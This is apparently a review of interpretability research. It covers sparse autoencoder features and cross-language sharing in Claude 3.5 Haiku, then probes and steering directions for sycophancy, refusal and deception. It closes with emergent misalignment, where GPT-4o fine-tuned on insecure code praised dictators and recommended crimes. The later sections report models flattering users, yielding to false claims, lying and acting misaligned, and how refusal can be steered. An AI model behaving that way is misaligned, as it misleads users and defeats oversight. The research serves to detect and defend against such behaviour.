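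"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the paper sorts the larger dictionary's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one, and treats those below 0.7 as novel. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of these latents fired on the phrase "make sure" and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its nearest latents in the smaller dictionary.

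Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem of combining several features into one latent. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three latents for colours and three for shapes, so that two fire for each object. A large one can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of a dictionary instead of on the network's activations. The dictionary had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents. On average, about four meta-latents were active for each latent.

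One latent fired on Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE rewrote its direction d as a weighted sum:

d(Einstein) ≈ a₁·d(scientists) + a₂·d(famous people) + a₃·d(Germany) + …

Other terms stood for astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Most of these also apply to other people and things, so the Einstein latent looks more like a combination that occurs often enough to have its own entry than a basic unit. Leask and colleagues tested whether such decompositions were informative by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance.

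The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine features that small ones represent separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the meta-latents leave out much of what makes up a latent such as "Einstein". The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty and size, and could split or merge concepts for the same reasons as any other dictionary, so its meta-latents are no better candidates for atoms than ordinary latents are.

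### Different random starts

Researchers can also check whether the list of features is unique by training the same dictionary again from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of two dictionaries one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the latents' encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too. Only 30% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42% between smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight, and many of these had clear interpretations.

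Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Dictionary design probably explains much of the difference, since Leask and colleagues used a sparsity penalty and Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared designs directly on GPT-2, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

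| Design | Latents firing at a time | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most repeatable design also reconstructed the activations least accurately, so stability alone is not a reason to prefer its feature count. Longer training did not eliminate the instability. With TopK, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

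The unstable latents tended to fire on surface details such as word fragments and punctuation, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the model than removing stable ones. Although the individual latents differed between runs, they mostly lay in a similar subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and twenty lay in a single plane. The dictionaries found the eighty almost every time, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Different runs could recover the same plane but divide it up differently.

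### Finding an opposite in three languages

Despite these problems, dictionaries can provide evidence of sharing that is hard to get from behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the outputs of the model's MLPs, with 30 million latents across all layers. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the latents affect one another and the output, and pruned it to the most influential latents. They then tested the graph by changing those latents in the original model.

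In one test, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three languages had much the same structure. Latents for smallness and for opposites activated latents for largeness, while a separate group tracked the language and selected the right word for it. Of the 27 latents in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so the most influential latents varied more between languages than the active ones did.

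Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the latents for opposites and added latents for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- **The word.** They replaced the latents for smallness with latents for heat, again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
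- **The language.** They replaced the latents that detect the prompt's language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first change required unnaturally strong activation of the synonym latents. The experiment set them to six times their usual value, and the output changed at about four times. Still, the threshold was similar in all three languages, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

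A latent that works across languages is better evidence of sharing than a joint probe, which can succeed on P by adding two separate representations together. Training puts little pressure on a large dictionary to combine them, because it can give each representation its own latents without more latents firing. Splitting and absorption mostly cause the opposite error, making shared representations look separate. Finding a latent that works across languages is therefore more informative than failing to find one.

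Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such sharing is by running the model on paragraphs and their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was high in the middle layers and low in the first and last ones. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its latents between languages that a smaller model does. The difference between the models was especially large for language pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

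The multilingual latents for "large" often act more strongly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on latents of their own. Whether Haiku has one representation of largeness or several depends on the layer, as it does in P, but in Haiku the languages share a representation in the middle layers and have separate ones in the early and late layers.

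### Addition outside sums

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. The second route uses a latent that fires when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that this latent also fires in texts that contain no sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it fired where a measurement had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45.

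The latent also fired on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. The latent is therefore not only active in the citation but also affects the model's prediction.

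The latents that represent the result of an addition can also have more than one causal role. Given (4 + 5) × 3, the latents for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9, but they also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. Other latents, which detect the kind of expression, help determine which answer the model gives.

These examples show that sharing happens, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their method also does not explain the attention layers. In the opposites example, the crucial step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing what the attention heads attend to, which the graph does not show.

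### No fact, or a poor instrument

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from a count that changes with the dictionary's size, design and random start. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly hold that latents are underdetermined as mechanisms, and advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Leask and colleagues don't know whether canonical units exist, and suggest looking for them by other methods while choosing dictionary sizes to suit the task.

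Dictionaries also go wrong when the true features are known, which is evidence that the method is at fault. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features. A dictionary with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, even though there were still four features. Bussmann and colleagues take their success with Matryoshka dictionaries as a sign that such failures are easier to fix than people had thought.

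However, these tests compare a dictionary with the list of features that researchers used to make the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary can disagree with that list and still describe a model correctly. A network trained on words might itself merge "short" and "starts with S". A dictionary that separated them would then describe the network incorrectly, even if it scored better on artificial data.

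Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that each side is right about some latents. Many latents recur in nearly every run on a trained network, but few do on a network with random weights, so a dictionary must be detecting something that training produced. But where runs find the same plane and divide it differently, there may be no fact about which division is correct, much as where one mechanism ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent.

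Even if there is no correct number of latents, there can still be a fact about whether two contexts share a representation. Dictionaries of two, four and six latents can all describe network M, and nothing in M makes one of those numbers correct. But M's activations for "true" in the two contexts are 60° apart regardless of which dictionary one trains, and setting h1 to zero removes what they have in common.

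## Sycophancy, refusal and deception

Sycophancy, refusal and deception each cover a range of behaviours, which may or may not come from one representation. But people working on language model safety often treat each as a single thing, for example by giving a model one sycophancy score or looking for the one direction that controls refusal.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, or flattery. A model is sycophantic if it says that 18 − 12 is 5 because the user thinks so, and also if it calls the user brilliant for asking. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether the same representation lies behind both. They compared three behaviours:

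- sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats the user's claim and the claim is wrong;
- genuine agreement, where the model repeats the user's claim and the claim is right;
- sycophantic praise, where the reply flatters the user, whatever the claim.

They built nine datasets of sums, translations, city locations, number comparisons and general facts. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions on which the model clearly preferred the right answer and gave it in at least 40 of 50 tries when no user had suggested an answer. In the praise examples, the user claimed to be a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so praising the user as brilliant for doing a subtraction was plainly excessive.

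For each behaviour, they calculated a direction at every layer from the activations at the end of the reply:

w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

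Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered three models by adding a multiple of w to the activation. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, first for the steered behaviour and then for the other behaviour that changed most.

| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 and 1.0 | 10.4 and 1.5 | 7.1 and 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 and 0.4 | 4.1 and 0.2 | 7.6 and 2.2 |
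| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 and 0.4 | 3.9 and 0.0 | 38.8 and 7.9 |

A layer counted as selective if steering there changed the target by at least 3 points and by at least three times as much as it changed anything else. Between 11% and 63% of layers met this standard, depending on the model and the behaviour.

The effects were smaller on harder questions, such as what lies underneath Denver Airport, where the user suggests a secret military base. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3% or raised it to 52.7%, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points. When the user kept up the pressure over a longer conversation, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two directions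 had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position.

The separation of praise from agreement is convincing but not very surprising, because the two behaviours involve different words. The separation of the two kinds of agreement is more interesting, because the same words, such as "I think so too", can express either.

### Agreement plus truth

In these datasets, the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the model's answer is true. A model with one signal for agreement, another for truth and none for sycophancy could therefore produce the same results.

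Let the activation be (a, st). Here a is +1 if the reply agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, t is +1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and s is the strength of the truth signal. Suppose the four combinations of a and t are equally common. The difference in averages is then proportional to (1, −s) for sycophantic agreement and (1, s) for genuine agreement, and the cosine between these directions is

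(1 − s²) / (1 + s²)

If early layers have not yet computed whether the answer is true, s is close to 0 and the cosine is close to 1. When the truth signal is as strong as the agreement signal, s is 1 and the cosine is 0. The observed cosines of 0.99 and 0.07 correspond to s of about 0.07 and 0.93.

The same two signals can also explain the selective steering. Suppose that s is 1, and that the model's tendency to agree is the first entry plus the second if the user is right, or the first entry minus the second if the user is wrong. This makes sense because a model drawn towards true answers should agree with true claims and reject false ones. Steering with strength α then changes the tendency to agree as follows:

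| Steering | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement, along (1, −1) | 0 | +2α |
| Away from genuine agreement, along (−1, −1) | −2α | 0 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that each direction affects only its own behaviour. They also removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations and checked whether they could still detect the others. In early layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, but in later layers each behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. This also follows from the two signals, because the directions for the two kinds of agreement coincide when s is 0 and are perpendicular when s is 1.

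The experiments therefore rule out a single signal for all agreement, but they don't establish that sycophantic agreement has its own representation. One could test this by comparing true and false answers that disagree with the user. If the direction from true to false answers matched the direction from genuine to sycophantic agreement, a general truth signal would be enough to explain the difference between the two kinds of agreement. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that the two directions might not match well, since their probes for five kinds of truth barely detected sycophantic lying. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

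### Facts and opinions

A model can also be sycophantic about matters with no right answer. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim but says the user was right after the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, the model starts out neutral but endorses the user's view after pushback. Both cases used the same ten pushback phrases.

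For each kind and each model, they collected 500 conversations where the model gave in and 500 where it didn't. They trained probes to tell these apart, with the following AUROCs:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
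| Both | Facts | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama separates them more. The joint probe does well in Llama too, but it would also do well in network P, where the two contexts use different vehicles.

Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the steering directions for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each direction changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the cosine similarity was −0.11. The factual direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, and the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59. When Baez and colleagues used each direction on the other kind of sycophancy, the changes were only 11 and 19 points.

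They also tried to reduce sycophancy in Llama with one combined direction, and then with two directions whose strengths they could set separately. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy they could reach without spoiling too many answers was 14% with one direction and 7% with two. For factual sycophancy, the lowest rates were 11% and 9%. This smaller gain may be luck, because setting two strengths means trying many more combinations than setting one.

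Whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions share a representation therefore seems to depend on the model. The evidence covers only two models, which differ in size and developer, so the reason is unknown. The low transfer in Llama could also reflect the wording of its replies. For example, a model may apologise for its mistake when it gives in on a fact, but it has no mistake to apologise for when it adopts the user's opinion. A probe that partly detected apologies would then transfer badly even if the two kinds of sycophancy shared a representation. Baez and colleagues controlled for length, topic and several other differences, but acknowledge that some probably remain.

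### Perfect clusters and different prompts

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that sycophancy separates into three modes, loosely based on human motives: warm agreement to keep the peace, flattery to win approval, and cautious agreement to avoid conflict. They used a language model to generate 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree, such as a manager praising a flawed project. For each situation, they had Gemma-2-9B play a person with one of these motives, or a neutral person.

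Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation for the neutral person from the activation for each mode in the same situation, to remove whatever the situation contributed. A standard clustering method then separated the three modes perfectly, and linear probes identified the mode without error from layer 14 onwards. The replies were much harder to tell apart. When they added a deliberately unsycophantic person, a language model that read only the replies identified which of the five people had written them 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

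The perfect clusters may reflect the descriptions the model read rather than separate mechanisms for agreement. Each mode had its own description, which was the same in all 948 situations, and the activation can carry a trace of that text whatever the model goes on to do. Descriptions of a baker, a plumber and a tailor might have produced equally perfect clusters, without showing that agreement has a separate mechanism for each occupation. Subtracting the neutral activation doesn't solve this, because it removes the effect of the situation and leaves the difference between descriptions.

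Jain and colleagues tried to rule this out with 80 new scenarios that had no description of a person. A probe trained on these scenarios identified the mode in 96.7% of cases at layer 18 and 100% at layer 22. But the text still differed by mode. The scenarios for warm agreement involved someone vulnerable who wanted reassurance, those for flattery offered status or promotion, and those for avoiding conflict involved someone angry or threatening. A probe could succeed by detecting vulnerability, ambition or anger in the text, whether or not these produced different kinds of sycophancy.

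A more informative test is to train a probe on the activations from the original descriptions and apply it to the new scenarios. At layer 18, this probe was right 35% of the time, about what guessing among three modes would give. Jain and colleagues then rescaled each set of activations to have the same average and spread, which removes any constant effect of the descriptions. Accuracy rose to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22, so the two sets share something. It might be a mode of sycophancy, but the descriptions and scenarios also share subject matter. For instance, the description of the conflict-avoidant person mentions backlash and disapproval, which also appear in the matching scenarios.

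The interventions suggest that the modes have much in common. Of 96 attention heads, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other two modes, and none mattered specifically for flattery or avoiding conflict. According to the results section, the modes mostly share the same heads, although the abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry". All three modes also differed from the neutral activation along nearly the same main direction, and they differed from one another mainly along weaker directions. After allowing for random directions, removing the directions for a mode had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output. The modes can therefore be perfectly separable even if they largely share a mechanism, and even if they make little difference to how the model produces its reply.

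### Eleven kinds of refusal

Language models decline requests for many reasons. The request may seem harmful, require an ability the model lacks, or leave out necessary information. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same is true of refusals for other reasons.

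They took 11 categories of prompt from four existing test sets and studied three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights. For each category, they calculated a direction from the activations just before the reply begins, subtracting the average on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that the model should decline. The table gives some of the cosines between these directions in Gemma-2-9B.

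| | Hate speech | Beyond the model's abilities | Incomplete request | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech | | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | | | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Incomplete request | | | | −0.06 |

Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 categories of refusal. They describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions as typical, but the cosines across all pairs ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. When they recalculated a category's direction from different prompts, the new direction had an average cosine of more than 0.95 with the old one, so the differences between categories aren't due to the small samples. The categories form two groups, one of refusals on grounds of safety and policy and the other of refusals because the request is impossible or unclear.

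Two directions have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a component that makes up half of each one's squared length, as in network M, which has one signal common to both contexts and another specific to each. The shared component may come partly from the method, because every category except XSTest used harmless prompts from the same collection. Any other difference between that collection and the prompts the model should decline could affect all ten directions. XSTest used its own harmless prompts, which may explain some of its low cosines.

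Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions reflected the topics of the prompts instead of the reasons for refusing. They sorted the prompts into 18 subjects and found that the categories overlapped considerably. Politics and law, for example, appeared in all 11 categories. They then rewrote prompts from one category to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusal, and recalculated the direction. Steering with the new direction changed the reasons the model gave. After one such rewrite, a model that had called a request illegal instead said that, as an AI, it could not act in the world. The effect was partial and varied between categories, but the experiment provides a control that the sycophancy clusters lack.

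### Whether to refuse and how

Although the directions differ, Joad and colleagues found that steering towards refusal along any of them had nearly the same effect. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each model refused half of each set before steering. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. They describe steering as a single control that makes the model more likely to refuse any prompt.

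Strong steering is a poor test of whether the directions are equivalent, because refusal rates near 100% can't differ much. At moderate strengths, the safety directions raised refusal faster than the directions for impossible or unclear requests. Even the highest strengths didn't always bring refusal near 100%. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests left refusal at 50% on harmful prompts and 47% on harmless ones, about where it had started.

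The directions did affect how a model refused. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts with the direction from requests that treat the model as human, all the refusals they sampled were about the limits of its abilities. With the direction from incomplete requests, Gemma asked for more information or said the request was unclear in 76% of its replies. In the other models, the refusals matched the type of request behind the direction less closely. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as human mostly led Qwen to refuse on safety grounds.

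Joad and colleagues then looked for sparse autoencoder latents that fired more often before refusals than before ordinary answers. They found a small core of latents that many categories shared and more latents, such as those for legal disclaimers, that were specific to one or a few categories. Steering with the average of a category's top ten latents produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless prompts as steering with the original directions.

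A shared latent may not represent the same thing everywhere, though. A language model labelled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most. It labelled latent 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" on the combined data, but "Unsupported modality request" on requests beyond the studied model's abilities. The latent may represent something general that covers both, or it may represent more than one thing, or the labels may simply describe the prompts that were available. The shared core also comes from activations just before the reply, when the studied model may already be set to refuse. Earlier activations might share less, because they would reflect what the model had detected about each request.

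### When perpendicular directions interact

If two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves the value along the other unchanged. For perpendicular directions r and v of length 1, and an activation x,

r · (x − (v·x)v) = r · x

because r·v is 0. But this holds only at the layer where the removal happens, since later layers can mix the two directions. Suppose an activation is (h1, h2) = (1, 1), and the next layer keeps h1 but replaces h2 with h1 + h2. The second entry is normally 2 after that layer. If someone sets h1 to 0 beforehand, it is only 1. The two entries are at right angles throughout, but removing the first halves the later value of the second.

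Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found such an interaction in practice. In Gemma 2 2B, they took two perpendicular directions that each affected refusal. Removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer in question:

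- the cosine between λ and the activation is the same whether or not one removes μ;
- the cosine between μ and the activation is the same whether or not one removes λ.

The standard is slightly too strict because removing μ also shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with λ even when μ and λ don't interact. For example, the activation (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the second direction, and this rises to 1 if the first entry becomes 0. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a single direction usually accounts for little of the activation's length, so the error should be small.

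Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that affected refusal and were nearly independent of one another, and found several in each model they tested. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. A search that rewards independence could find directions that the model hardly uses, but this is less likely here because they also found that changing the prompt could alter how strongly one of the directions appeared.

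Even so, independent representations don't necessarily have separate effects on behaviour. In network P, setting either h1 or h2 to 0 never changes the other. They are therefore independent in the sense that Wollschläger and colleagues intend, but both feed the same output.

### Kinds of deception

A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. Deception also ranges from giving a wrong answer on request to hiding a plan over a long conversation. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that the simpler kinds probably have their own mechanisms. This is plausible because the tasks differ so much. A model told to answer wrongly can work out the right answer and then give another. To hide a plan, it would also have to keep track of what the other person knows and what might give the plan away. If each kind of deception has its own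 mechanism, a detector that works perfectly on simple lies could miss hidden plans, which matter most.

Many of the 2026 studies of deception probes varied different things, which helps explain why their results look contradictory. The probes that transferred perfectly in *Rift* were tested only on a change of subject, and Al Zami and colleagues changed only the role-play questions. Yoo and Skapars changed the kind of deception, and their first probe performed poorly. A signal that works for every subject could still be specific to one kind of lie. Ying and colleagues' results, from a 70-billion-weight model, fall in between, since their probes for ordinary truth transferred better to some kinds of deception than to others.

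What a probe for deception detects also depends on how researchers choose the examples. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Let k be +1 if it knows that the answer is yes and −1 if it knows that the answer is no, and let m be +1 if it says yes and −1 if it says no. The model lies when k and m differ. If its activation is (k, m) and all four combinations are equally common, lies and honest answers have the same average activation:

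| | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Lies | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

No linear probe can reliably tell these lies from honest answers, even though the activation contains both what the model knows and what it says, which is enough to identify a lie. If a linear probe succeeds on balanced examples, the model must also represent something else, such as a conflict between the two. But if the correct answer is always yes, a probe can identify every lie from the model's answer alone, and it would then fail on questions where the correct answer is no.

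If every lie in the examples follows an instruction to lie and no honest answer does, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. It would then transfer well to any subject and any question, and so appear to detect deception in general, but it would miss lies told without an instruction. The sycophantic modes had the same problem, because each cluster had its own prompt. To show that lies with and without an instruction share a representation, researchers would have to train a probe on one kind and find that it works on the other, and both sets would need to include honest answers to equally suspicious prompts.

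### Several reasons, one control

The results on refusal make more sense if several reasons for refusing act through one control. Suppose a model refuses whenever h1 + h2 is above some threshold, where h1 is high for dangerous requests and h2 is high for unclear ones. Probes for the two reasons find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Steering with strength α along either direction raises the sum by α. The model therefore has two representations if we count the directions that probes find, and one control if we count by the effect of steering on refusal.

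Real directions may differ in how much they raise the sum. If one raises it by α per unit of strength and another by α/2, steering at strength 40 along the second has the same effect as strength 20 along the first. Both directions produce the same combinations of refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, but at different strengths. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that the curves have a similar shape but level off at different points. A better test of a single control would therefore compare directions at strengths that produce the same moderate refusal rate on harmful prompts, and check whether their refusal rates on harmless prompts also match.

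The differences in refusal style are also consistent with this. The sum h1 + h2 could determine whether the model refuses, while the difference h1 − h2 determines whether it warns of harm or asks for more information. Steering by the same amount along (1, 0) or (0, 1) changes the sum equally but moves the difference in opposite directions. An observer would therefore find one control by recording only refusals, and two by also recording the reasons given for them.

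Counting the directions that work for steering is a poor way to count representations. In network S, which keeps its signal in h1, adding to h2 also raises the output, although S never uses h2. Any mixture of the two directions with positive weights works too. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. A cone contains all such mixtures of a few perpendicular directions. If they had tested only steering, the cones would be weak evidence of several mechanisms, because a single weighted sum would also respond to every direction in a cone. But they also required each direction to pass an ablation test, which h2 in S would fail.

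The sycophantic behaviours that researchers have compared converge less. Agreement and praise lead to different words, so they have no obvious output in common, and steering can change one without the other. In Llama, the steering directions for giving in on a fact and giving in on an opinion were nearly at right angles, but each still had some effect on the other behaviour, perhaps because both end with the model taking the user's side.

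Deception may have no final control of this sort, because "yes" can be honest in one conversation and a lie in another. If different kinds of deception share a representation, it is more likely to occur earlier in the computation, perhaps as a signal that the answer conflicts with what the model represents as true. Probes could then detect something common to many lies even if no single steering direction made the model honest.

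## Goals and traits that spread after narrow fine-tuning

Researchers can also test for a shared representation by training a behaviour in one context and checking whether it appears in others. If it does, the behaviour may have the same cause in each context. For example, fine-tuning the output weights on context A also changes the output in context B in network S, which uses h1 in both contexts, but not in network P, which uses h2 in B.

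However, a behaviour can spread even between separate vehicles. Suppose the output of P is w₁h1 + w₂h2 + c, where both weights start at 1 and the constant c starts at 0. These three numbers are then trained to make P output −1 on examples from context A where t is +1. On those examples, w₁ and c have the same effect on the output, so training lowers each by 1. w₂ doesn't change because h2 is always 0. In context B, the output is now 0 for true statements and −2 for false ones, instead of +1 and −1. The change in c has moved every answer in B towards "false", although the two contexts still have separate vehicles for truth.

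Fine-tuning can slightly change many of a language model's billions of weights. A behaviour might therefore spread because of many small side effects, like the change in c, rather than a shared cause. To distinguish the two, researchers need control data and interventions as well as evidence of the spread.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In the best-known example, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same vulnerable code as material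 for a security course. The spread therefore seems to depend on both the code and what the examples imply about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The questions, judges and thresholds vary, so rates are comparable only within a study.

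In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of spread from bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics. A version of GPT-4o trained to give bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that such training draws on a representation the model already has.

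### Persona latents

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation at OpenAI with a sparse autoencoder. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. Run the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and rank the latents by how much their average activation increased.
3. Steer the original model with each of 1,000 high-ranking latents, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
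4. Steer the misaligned models away from these ten, and read the texts that activate each one most.

The strongest was latent 10, which activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent, where a persona is a character with consistent traits. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model answer like a comically evil character, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the subjects Wang and colleagues examined.

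One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters during its original training on text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training examples more probable. Those characters also do other bad things, so the misbehaviour spreads.

Many of the other nine latents represent kinds of sarcasm, and steering with different latents caused different misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model also had its own mix of misbehaviours, and no single latent reproduced any of these mixes. These differences make it unlikely that strengthening one character explains all the misbehaviour, though the ten latents may not be ten separate representations, since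 a large dictionary can split one representation into several.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal and empathetic language became less active. Only 7% to 27% of latents changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. This is some evidence that the change is not made up of many small, unrelated effects, although a few large changes in activations could come from small changes to many weights.

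A latent can also change before behaviour does. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became substantially more active while the misalignment score was still zero. From behaviour alone, they would have concluded that nothing had spread.

### What retraining reverses

Wang and colleagues then retrained the insecure-code model on good examples. After 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. After 120 examples of good health advice instead, the score was 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, all the misbehaviours decreased, but some had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

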